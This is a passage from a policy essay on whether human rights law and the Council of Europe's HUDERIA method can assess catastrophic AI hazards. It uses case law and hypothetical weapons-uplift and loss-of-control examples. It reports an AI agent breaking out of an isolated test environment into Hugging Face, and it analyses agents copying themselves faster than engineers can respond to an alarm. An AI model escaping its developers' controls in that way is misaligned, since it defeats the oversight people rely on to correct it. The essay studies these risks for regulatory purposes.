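Druzin and colleagues build their argument on this kind of material. The Court applied Article 2 to a natural disaster, so a threat to life need not come from a human being, and a state would have to protect people from an AI system that had escaped its developers. States must also deal with dangers that begin on their territory and kill people elsewhere. To address uncertainty about how likely an AI catastrophe is, Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle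 of international law. They cite Yuval Shany, lead author of General Comment 36, who said that states must deal with the causes of violations and cannot wait until the last minute. They conclude that states should assess the dangers of AI and regulate developers accordingly. The European Court has said that regulating hazardous activities includes setting rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.

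These precedents on pollution may not extend to AI. The Committee endorsed precaution in a paragraph on the environment. In the Italian case, everyone agreed that the toxic waste was there, and the judges could leave open how it had affected each person. By contrast, specialists disagree about how great the danger of an AI catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle means, and that some read it as allowing, but not obliging, states to regulate uncertain dangers.

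Two of the decisions they cite also show how demanding these bodies can be. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas. Druzin and colleagues cite the decision because the Committee considered a threat 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. The European Court found that they had not shown a specific and imminent danger to themselves. That case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, and it is nearly thirty years old. Even so, a power station that runs safely but has a small chance of a disastrous accident is a closer match for a tail risk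 than decades of visible pollution.

### Severity before likelihood

For companies, the argument rests on the UN Guiding Principles. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its effects on human rights at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irreversible. The UN's guide to the principles gives severity more weight than likelihood in such decisions. A catastrophe is extreme in scale, scope and irreversibility, so a developer that follows the principles should treat it as one of its highest priorities.

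The industrial process that kills about ten people a year and the laboratory that might one day kill a million have the same expected loss, so a manager who compares only expected losses has no reason to deal with either first. A manager who ranks them by severity starts with the laboratory, even if better equipment makes an accident there a hundred times less likely. Likewise, the developer in example B could not put weapons uplift at the bottom of its list merely because a successful attack is unlikely.

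Ranking by severity has an advantage over methods in which a low probability cancels out an enormous loss. But if severity were the only criterion, a company would have to begin with the worst disaster anyone could describe, however fanciful. The guide allows companies to consider probability in some circumstances, which helps but does not settle which dangers to exclude. Using the Committee's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" as a filter, a developer could first set aside dangers for which it had no evidence and then rank the rest by severity. Example B would stay on the list if there were evidence that the model helps people past the hardest steps in making a weapon.

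Principle 24 sets which harms a company must address first when it has to choose, but the company remains responsible for the others. It does not permit the company to spend everything on the laboratory, and the ten people who will almost certainly die next year in the industrial process could fairly object if it did. The guide also treats any harm as severe if it is extreme on one dimension, so the preventable death of a single user belongs high on the list.

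### Who has to act

The Guiding Principles apply to companies but do not bind them, and the Covenant and the European Convention bind only states. Druzin and colleagues accept that private companies currently have no duty under international human rights law to take precautions against an AI catastrophe. A state can pass its own duty on through legislation, which makes the developer answerable under that law. Without such legislation, the victims' claim under human rights law is against the government.

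Geography also limits the claim, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, outside the European Court's jurisdiction. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not accept individual complaints to the Committee, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

Governments can also ignore what experts have written. In *The future of human rights*, the human rights scholar Dawes describes a 2021 conference in Geneva on adding autonomous weapons to a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Thirty countries had called for a complete ban, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel stopped the negotiations before they began. The Committee had called for restraint three years earlier, in General Comment 36. Dawes takes this and the weak outcome of that year's climate summit as evidence that current institutions are not ready for existential risks.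 Both examples are political negotiations, so they show less about courts, which can rule against a government that does not want to act. But courts are slow. According to the parliamentary commission, the authorities already knew of the dumping 37 years before the Italian judgment.

### Example B in court

Suppose that the developer in example B is based in a Council of Europe state, that the group succeeds, and that relatives of the dead bring a case against that state. Their better argument would be that releasing such a model is a dangerous activity and that the state failed to regulate it. An argument that the police should have stopped the group would be weak unless the police had known about it. To succeed on the first argument, the relatives would have to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger. If the developer had sent a regulator test results that showed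 serious uplift, those results could serve as evidence of this, as the 1991 report on the rubbish tip did.

Causation would be hard to prove, because the attack might have succeeded without the model, but this might not defeat the claim. Under the *Osman* test, the relatives would need to show that reasonable measures might have been expected to avoid the risk, which is easier than proving that those measures would have prevented the deaths. A violation is also possible when several parties share responsibility. After the explosion in Istanbul, experts working for the prosecutor divided the blame among two councils, a ministry, the national government and the slum's inhabitants, and the Court still held Turkey responsible. The Italian judgment would be of limited help to the relatives. The applicants in that case did not have to prove what the waste had done to their bodies, but their exposure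 to it was well established. In example B, the relatives would first have to establish that the group had used the model.

Someone who complained about the yearly 0.6% chance of an attack before one had happened would probably lose. In the Court's case law, an "imminent" risk has to be close to the applicant in both space and time, and nobody knows where or when an attack might come. The applicant could not claim to be in more danger than anyone else, and an association could not easily bring the case instead, because the Court has confined its more generous rule for associations to climate change. The case law would therefore help bereaved families more than people who want to prevent an attack, although a government that expects to lose to those families later has some reason to act now.

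### Example C in court

Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the governments in example C can hardly call it unforeseeable that an AI agent might get past its developer's controls. They could still deny that mass death was foreseeable, since that break-in killed nobody. The best reply is the rule in the Italian judgment that a state that knows of a serious general danger must investigate its extent, and cannot use its failure to do so as an excuse. A lawyer could argue that a government that knows of such escapes must at least find out what a more capable system could do. This would extend the judgment considerably, because in Campania there was already evidence that people were falling ill.

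The duty is most useful before the agent escapes, because the agent might copy itself within minutes, whereas a human rights case takes years. If the damage was limited, the state would have to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues argue that developers should bear more responsibility, not less, if they go ahead when they cannot predict what their system will do. They concede that the point may be moot if the system ended humanity.

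### Finding the danger

The Court's judges look for a danger to life, authorities who knew or should have known about it, and reasonable steps that those authorities did not take. Their judgments do not depend on the three units in the welfare office's assessment. An assessor could ask the developer in example B about the same things and get more useful answers than "everyone" and "any use of the model". The answers would include the results of tests for weapons uplift, the names of the people who received them, and the safeguards that those people decided to add or leave out.

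But the judges start from a danger that somebody else has found. A committee that included a professor of environmental engineering identified the risk of a methane explosion at the Istanbul tip. In the Italian case, the Court held that the authorities' first task was to identify the polluted areas and the extent of the contamination, and it criticised them for having no systematic approach to this before 2013. It did not tell them which substances to look for or how to sample the soil, and it leaves states wide latitude in choosing measures. Druzin and colleagues likewise leave the specific forms of AI regulation to later research.

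Testing models for dangerous capabilities and tracing how controls could fail are the AI equivalent of soil sampling. A lawyer could argue from the case law that the state should require someone to look for flaws, such as an agent being able to copy itself before engineers can respond to an alarm. To find that flaw, an analyst would still have to compare how long the copying takes with how long the engineers need to respond.

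## The case for assessing rights harms and catastrophic hazards separately

A third view is that rights harms and catastrophic hazards should be assessed separately, with different staff and methods. The analyst who looks for flaws in the controls on an AI agent need not be the person who checks whether a welfare system treats applicants born abroad fairly. Some rights advocates lean toward this view because they fear that catastrophic categories will draw attention and money from harms that are already happening. Some safety researchers lean toward it because they think a rights form would dilute technical work on threats, which needs specialist testing and sometimes secrecy. Neither group usually asks for two assessments explicitly, but the position follows from their objections.

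### Fears about attention and money

In November 2023, the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, which focused on "frontier" risks, including catastrophic ones. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, responded by publishing Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*. Marsh accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones, but objected that catastrophic risks already had the attention of well-funded organisations and eager journalists, while people harmed by decisions about welfare or credit had little power to be heard. Technology companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in the previous year, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. The €113 million covers lobbying in general, so it is better evidence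 of the companies' power than of any harm done by worrying about catastrophes.

Two years later, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a common way of ranking them. If an analyst multiplies even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the product exceeds any harm to people alive today. Even without counting future generations, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, so the welfare office's 400 wrongful refusals would stay near the bottom of a shared list whatever the office did. Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other". Their alternative includes tools for fundamental rights impact assessment that draw on a wide range of people. The ranking problem is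 a good reason not to put both kinds of risk on one scale, but a weaker reason for separate assessments, because an assessor could report both in one document without adding them up.

AlgorithmWatch's criticism became sharper in 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives talk up future dangers to make present ones look small and to make themselves seem the only people able to manage the technology. Lennard (2026) made a similar case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

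The fear of displacement is common among rights groups, but many of their allies now campaign on both kinds of harm together, some out of the same distrust. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future asks for laws that hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. The American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

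### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
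- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians aim their legislation at systems that may exist later.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. It follows from the two premises that the talk does distract from those harms, so a critic has to reject one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both effects. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, though they usually play down the risks there. Companies still react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took an image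 generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that concern about future systems can strengthen the case for regulating current ones. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer's work to remove bias from training data may not help against an existential risk.

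This reply refutes the sweeping version of the argument but is weaker against a modest version, in which catastrophe takes some attention from rights in some institutions. The deepfake laws show that politicians still act on present harms, but a rights advocate could answer that they would have acted more without the talk of extinction. The comparison with tobacco can also support either side, since Kayser-Bril treats the AI executives' departure from the usual denials as the sign of a new strategy. One of the philosophers, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which AlgorithmWatch counts among the influential organisations behind the focus on existential risk. That affiliation does not make the reasoning wrong. Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from rights depends on what would have happened without it, and examples alone cannot establish that for either side.

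### An experiment with headlines

An experiment can test, at least among the public, whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys with 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later surveys also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

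The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, compared with the control group. A negative number would suggest distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some will look true by luck. The adjusted P value corrects for this. It measures how easily chance could produce such a result, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

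| Survey | Participants | Effect on ratings of immediate harms | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability: +0.18 on a 5-point scale | 0.00 |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact: −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| | | Likelihood: +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability: +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
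| | | Impact: +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |
| | | Likelihood: +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop in perceived impact in the second survey, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third survey. The headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. Participants in every group still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them. So reading about catastrophe does not seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least after five headlines. Years of such coverage might have a different effect, and participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them.

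Governments do have to choose between rights harms and catastrophic hazards when they set budgets and write laws. Suppose 70% of voters worry about unfair welfare systems both before and after a summit on catastrophic risk. A ministry with ten AI inspectors could still move six of them from welfare systems to weapons tests, and no survey of voters would detect the change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise takes the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

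If displacement occurs, it probably happens through officials and funders more than through the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They also report that people become more concerned when they hear about harms close to them, such as lost jobs.

### Mandates, laws and summits

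The clearest case of an institution separating rights harms from catastrophic hazards is in Britain. According to Meyer (2025), the AI Safety Institute that the government founded in 2023 was to work on weapons and loss of control and, to a lesser extent, on misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes, such as a competition for technical and social remedies for discrimination. An associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned".

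In this case, a prominent institution dropped bias from its remit but kept weapons. Kyle gave no figures for the other programmes, so it is unclear whether work on bias also lost funding overall. The government's motives were also mixed. Kyle warned that the models themselves might be a source of danger, but Fortune (2025) also quotes him presenting the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

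Economic motives complicate the European evidence as well. Kayser-Bril points out that the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023 and pressed for a weaker AI Act a few months later. But the order of events does not prove that one caused the other, and the final Act still contained the rights assessment in Article 27. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models later made rights risks optional while keeping loss of control mandatory, which looks more like displacement. However, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) responds to a different justification for the change, that it would make compliance easier for companies.

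India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 offers a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to rights, because catastrophe was no longer the theme. Tech Policy Press found "innovation" and "growth" throughout the agenda, but almost no mention of human rights, surveillance or discrimination in the titles of the main sessions. Amnesty International blamed a race for power and growth. According to the AI Now Institute (2026), the British summit that AlgorithmWatch had criticised ended up provoking a heated debate about existing harms. Two summits with different hosts cannot settle the matter, but India's suggests that governments can neglect rights even when catastrophe is not the theme.

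### Secrecy and consultation

Safety researchers have an independent reason for separating the two assessments. In example B, a useful test report would identify the steps at which the model helped most, and attackers could learn from the same page what to ask. The testers also need enough biology or chemistry to tell a useful answer from one that only sounds right. Kyle's letter describes an institute organised around such work, with staff who collaborate with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national cyber security agency. If the developer put these tests into a rights form, it would have to remove the most important findings before consulting anyone. A welfare office would also gain nothing from filling in a line on weapons uplift, since its answer would probably be "none".

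A rights assessment, by contrast, needs openness. Applicants born abroad can help the welfare office explain its system's errors only if they know what the system does, so a secret assessment would lose much of its value.

The conflict is real for weapons but narrower than it looks. METR published a detailed account of the break-in at Hugging Face, so assessors of hazards like example C can be fairly open. Even in example B, only some of the details are too dangerous to publish. The developer could publish who tested the model, which safeguards it added and how these affect ordinary users, and show the rest to a regulator with security clearance.

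Secrecy also suits companies for other reasons. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an earlier draft of the EU code encouraged companies to publish their safety documents and let them black out dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The next draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, which made non-publication the default. Members of the European Parliament complained to IAPP, a privacy association, about further last-minute cuts to public transparency in the final version. If the whole catastrophe assessment is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a page was withheld because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company.

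### Hazards that belong to neither assessor

Separate assessments can miss a hazard that fits neither category. Suppose a national police force uses a general-purpose model to link camera footage, phone records and social media posts for 30 million residents. A rights assessor would record an interference with privacy and might accept the system on condition that a judge approves each search. A catastrophe assessor would find no weapon and no agent out of control. But a government that refused to leave office could use the same system to identify everyone at a protest within hours, and neither assessor would have considered whether citizens could ever remove that government.

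Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how hazards like this could grow into a catastrophe, and counts a permanent dictatorship as one. In the model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as surveillance, disinformation and unemployment. These harms interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of each alone, and the total is large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. Two assessors who each add up their own list would miss the harm that comes from the interaction. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. Loi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion starting from rights. In their account, rights violations erode democracy, which leads to failures of coordination and an inability to deal with existential threats. They say their claim that such chains are neglected still needs empirical research.

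Some of the dangers that specialists worry about most would fall into the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power second, with 23.5%. Governments could close this particular gap by making one assessor responsible for the centralisation of power, but they would have to do the same for every such hazard they could foresee.

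Ordinary harms can also go unassessed. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If a company builds a translation app on such a model, the app may not count as high-risk, so nobody has to assess its effects on rights. Even the maker of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information, and it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. The model's developer could find and correct the prejudice, but it has no reason to look for it if its assessment covers only catastrophes.

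Safety measures can also restrict rights. Suppose the developer in example B has a filter that scans five million conversations a day for signs of weapons work, and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000. The developer's staff would then read 500 innocent conversations every day, or about 180,000 a year. Some of the people flagged will be biology students who lose their accounts. An assessor who looks only at catastrophic hazards would conclude that the filter works well, and the rights assessor might never hear of it.

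*Whose Safety?* (2026), which proposes a study of how AI safety research deals with anti-Black racism, predicts that researchers will label racial harm as bias even when a safety measure causes it. That is still a hypothesis, but the developer could check its own filter for the same blind spot. If the filter relies on a model that misreads a dialect, it may flag that dialect's speakers more often. To find out, a rights assessor would need the filter's error rates for each group of users. The developer has good reason to hide the filter's rules from attackers, but it could share the error rates, which would help them much less.

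## How the Council of Europe's HUDERIA treats democracy, the rule of law and catastrophe

A rights assessor and a catastrophe assessor, working separately, could both approve a police surveillance system that later helps a government stay in power. HUDERIA covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in a single assessment, so an assessor using it might notice this hazard. It is also broader than Article 27 because both companies and public authorities can use it, and they can start while they are still designing a system. If any existing rights-based method can be used to describe examples B and C, HUDERIA should have a good chance.

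### A method without legal force

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the current text, came out in April and combines two documents. The methodology explains the steps of an assessment in general terms. For the first step, the model supplies questions about risk factors, a list of 17 areas of concern, and a table that matches sectors with those areas. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the model on 25 February 2026.

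The lists are new. When an expert committee adopted the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it left them for the following year. The April edition still lacks the guidance on who is responsible for what and the detailed material on consultation. A Council of Europe body called CDNET was due to adopt both in 2026.

HUDERIA has no legal effect, and its lists are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. The Council of Europe says that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing" its treaty on AI. Council of Europe staff originally wanted to put the method in an appendix to the treaty and have national authorities supervise its use, as set out in their *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), which drew on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London. Under the final treaty,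 states must manage the risks of AI but may choose how to assess them, as long as they meet the treaty's basic requirements.

### The Framework Convention

That treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and the first states signed it that September. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), the treaty creates no new human rights but applies existing obligations to every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. The report lists the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain among the texts that inspired the negotiations, so the negotiators knew about the debate over catastrophic risks.

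The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force three months after five ratifications, three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so three member states still need to ratify the treaty.

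Even in force, the treaty would leave gaps in its coverage of catastrophic hazards. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. A security agency's tests for weapons uplift would probably fall under the national security exception. The commercial model in example B would not, because the treaty still covers "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and security uses, when the intended use is unrelated to national security.

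The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Before its test in July 2026, OpenAI could have claimed this exemption because the main model was an unreleased prototype in a supposedly isolated environment. The claim would have looked much weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Each state declares how it will deal with companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while the EU will do so through the AI Act. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova studied the negotiating documents and found that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, including in the treaty's risk-based approach. HUDERIA was therefore written as optional guidance for a treaty whose protections states had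 already lowered.

### From context to mitigation

A HUDERIA assessment has four elements, though users may change their order or use only some of them. Context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, normally comes first. The assessor describes the system's purpose and setting, and lists the people who may affect the system or be affected by it. This step improves on Article 27 for example B, because a developer could list attackers as well as customers and victims.

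The assessor then works through the risk factors, which are features that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Next, the assessor maps the possible impacts and makes a first estimate of their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. COBRA ends with triage, in which the assessor decides how much more work the system needs. The assessor also answers "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. The welfare office, for instance, would have to consider whether more caseworkers could do the same job with less risk.

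Stakeholder engagement, the second element, is optional. The assessors work out who is most at risk, consider how their own training, work experience and social position limit what they notice, and then choose whom to consult and how. An honest team in example B might realise that none of its members knew any biology. The Council of Europe suggests that teams consider bringing in outside experts, who could fill that gap, but the example it gives is expertise in human rights law. Its list of useful expertise within the team includes human rights, data protection, security and AI testing, but not weapons or disease. Assessors should publish their findings "where appropriate", which lets the developer withhold details that would help an attacker.

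In the risk and impact assessment, the assessor works out how each harm could come about and estimates the four variables again more carefully. A bow tie diagram or STPA, the method that treats safety as a matter of control, would fit naturally here, although HUDERIA mentions neither. The assessor also considers cumulative effects, such as whether a system could do wider damage in combination with others that serve similar purposes. Considering these effects would help with a city that adds sensors and algorithms one project at a time, but less with the catastrophe that Bales describes, which grows out of several different kinds of harm.

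The mitigation plan ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them. This ranking suits catastrophic hazards because neither restoration nor compensation can help people who have died. The assessors should then review their work throughout the system's life, including after events with harmful or unintended consequences and when new forms of misuse appear. Under such a rule, the alarm that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised in June would have been a reason to look again at the tests that followed.

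### What areas 16 and 17 add

Most of the 17 areas of concern are familiar rights or groups of rights, such as privacy, property and education. Areas 16 (democracy) and 17 (the rule of law) let an assessor record societal harm, which is damage to the shared interests that Smuha found individual rights protect poorly.

Suppose two million people ask a chatbot how to register for an election, and it gives 1% of them the wrong deadline. About 20,000 people could lose their vote, and an assessor could record an infringement for each of them. But if the winner's majority is only 5,000 votes, everyone else in the country is harmed too, because they can no longer be sure who should have won. Area 16 lets the assessor record this second harm, which no single voter could easily take to court.

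The Council of Europe also suggests weighing the two kinds of harm differently. For human rights, an assessor may take account of grave effects on a few people and of mild effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, the relevant effects are wide and long-lasting ones on people, institutions and society in general. Neither description includes grave effects on many people, such as a mass killing, so an assessor will find no guidance on catastrophe there. The Council probably thought that nobody would overlook such a harm and wanted to keep less obvious ones from being missed.

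Area 16 describes democracy mostly in terms of individuals. It begins with people's ability to vote, stand for office and take part in public affairs, and the legal provisions in the entry are mostly personal rights, such as freedom of expression and assembly. The entry also covers political pluralism and independent media, but it describes pluralism as depending "in large part" on the protection of human rights. The examples of AI-related risks are mainly ways of deceiving, manipulating or intimidating citizens. They do not include a government that no longer needs its citizens' consent, or a parliament that has handed its decisions to an AI system.

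Area 17 deals more directly with institutions. It covers courts, legislatures, anti-corruption bodies and data protection authorities, and its examples include risks to the separation of powers and to oversight of the executive. For democracy, the treaty's explanatory report has a better list, including checks and balances between the branches of government, the division of power between national and local levels, and majority rule that respects political minorities. An assessor could use that list to describe how an institution might fail without first describing the failure as a harm to somebody's right to take part.

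These areas do help with the police surveillance system. Area 2 covers mass surveillance, area 8 covers the surveillance of people at meetings, area 16 covers intimidation, and area 17 covers oversight of the executive. An assessor who read all four would probably consider how a government that refused to leave office could use the system.

An assessor who started from the sector table might not connect policing with democracy. The police row lists eleven areas, including the rule of law but not democracy. Democracy appears only in the six rows on democratic processes, which cover subjects such as elections and the media. One of those rows includes the identification of people at assemblies, so an assessor who read beyond the police row could find the connection.

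### Examples B and C under HUDERIA

None of the 17 areas mentions weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or the loss of human control over an AI system. The right to life is among the legal provisions for area 1, physical and mental integrity, and area 15, the environment. The AI-related risks in area 1 are opaque decisions, faulty design, manipulation and the treatment of people as objects. Area 9 comes closest to describing a loss of control, with the risk that rapid advances without human oversight could leave gaps in the protection of property.

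The questions about risk factors are more promising. Each has a code, with A for the setting where people will use the system, B for its design and development, and C for its deployment. The table shows how the most relevant questions apply to the two examples.

| Question | Subject | Example B: weapons uplift | Example C: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3.1, A.3.2 | Reach and number of people affected if the system works as designed or scales well | Brings in millions of users, but not an attack's victims | Brings in the company's own staff |
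| B.4.1 | Motives and opportunities for malicious actors | Fits well | Fits only if an outsider takes part |
| B.6.6 | Human override, and limits that keep the system within its scope | Little help | Fits well, if the assessor gets that far |
| B.6.7 | New uses, including dual use and "capability escalation" | Fits well | Fits if the agent gains new abilities |
| C.5.1 | High automation or autonomy | Little help | Fits partly |
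| C.6.1 | Malfunction, misuse and malicious use | Fits well | Fits as a malfunction |
| C.7.1 | Closeness to decisions or actions that affect rights | Suggests a low risk | Suggests a low risk |

In example B, a developer who answered B.4.1, B.6.7 and C.6.1 carefully would have to consider the group that wants to kill people. One of the zero questions is even more useful, because it concerns the "marginal risk" that AI adds to the existing situation, and weapons uplift is such a risk. The developer would compare the yearly chance of a successful attack without the model, about 0.2%, with the 0.6% chance once the group can use it. The fields of Article 27 do not require this comparison.

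The examples for these questions are much milder. For B.6.7, the Council of Europe describes a face recognition system that was meant for checking identities but is then used to spot petty criminals at a concert. For C.6.1, the large-scale harm is the spread of false information. The Council does not define "capability escalation", so one developer might take it to mean that a model has acquired dangerous knowledge of biology, and another that an app has gained a new feature. B.6.7 also calls for a new assessment when a system is used for a new purpose. In example B, the developer would have to know about a use that the group has strong reasons to hide.

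HUDERIA is less helpful for example C, although C.5.1 seems relevant at first. It covers systems that act with little human control, and includes a warning that people may have an "illusory" sense of oversight when the system is really doing the work. But it attributes this illusion to people relying too much on the system's output. The engineer in example C was not relying on the agent at all, but had thirty minutes to respond to an alarm when the agent needed only ten to copy itself. An assessor could answer C.5.1 conscientiously and recommend more vigilant engineers without addressing this difference in speed.

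B.6.6 addresses the danger more directly, because it covers built-in limits that prevent a system from "autonomously exceeding its intended scope". An engineer could read that as a reason to make the agent's access lapse every five minutes. But the question applies only to systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, and the agent's job is to write software on the company's own computers. A developer who considered only that job would skip the question. B.2.1, on new and unproven techniques, has no such condition. It recommends independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot when a design has no track record, which would be sensible advice for the developer in example C.

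The entries for the worst outcome in example C would go under areas 16 and 17. If people permanently lost control of their institutions to an AI system, they could no longer influence the decisions that govern them, and the most powerful actor in the society would answer to no law. These entries fit the descriptions of democracy and the rule of law, and they are better than "everyone" and "the right to life" because they describe a loss that could occur without any deaths. They still do not help the developer find the fault that would cause that loss.

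### Leaving the assessment early

Two parts of HUDERIA could lead an assessor to drop examples B and C before reaching the detailed stages. One is C.7.1, under which a system that makes decisions, or substantially informs them, may carry a higher risk than one that gives only peripheral support. This is reasonable for the welfare office, where a tool that rejects applications is more dangerous than one that sorts the post. But in example B, the model only answers questions, and other people decide to attack. The agent in example C makes no decisions about anyone's rights as long as it does the work its developer gave it. By this test, the welfare system looks more dangerous than either of them.

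The other is the triage rule. The Council of Europe says the later elements may be unnecessary if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Because of the "or", a low probability is enough, however large the harm. An assessor could call the 0.6% yearly chance in example B unlikely and stop. On the same reading, the industrial process, whose deaths are almost certain, would go on to a full assessment and the laboratory that might kill a million people would not, although both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year.

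That reading is not compulsory, because the rule is only that an assessor "could" reach this conclusion. The same paragraph also allows for a range of further measures where the potential impacts are serious. The impacts in example B are unlikely but serious, and the text does not specify which consideration should prevail. It also sets no period over which to judge likelihood. The 0.6% chance in one year becomes about 6% over ten years, which fewer people would dismiss. The rule is still softer than the one in the 2022 outline, which would have excluded a system from the method if it did not seem likely to pose a significant risk.

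The UN's guide puts severity first, so it would favour carrying on. HUDERIA considers probability alongside severity, both in triage and in deciding which harms to tackle first. The reason is practical, since triage is meant to spare the makers of low-risk systems a burdensome process. A developer of spelling checkers, for example, should not have to consult the public about remote disasters. But a rule that excused only impacts that were both unlikely and minor would spare that developer too.

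HUDERIA's treatment of probability raises a further difficulty. The Council of Europe writes that the level of probability generally depends on the kind, quantity and quality of information that a risk is likely to materialise. This works for the welfare office, which has plenty of information from last year's applications. But there is little information about a hazard that has never caused harm, so an assessor could easily record its probability as low when it should be recorded as "unknown". An assessor who followed the European Court of Human Rights in the Italian waste case would treat missing evidence about a serious danger as a reason for a longer assessment.

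### The energy row

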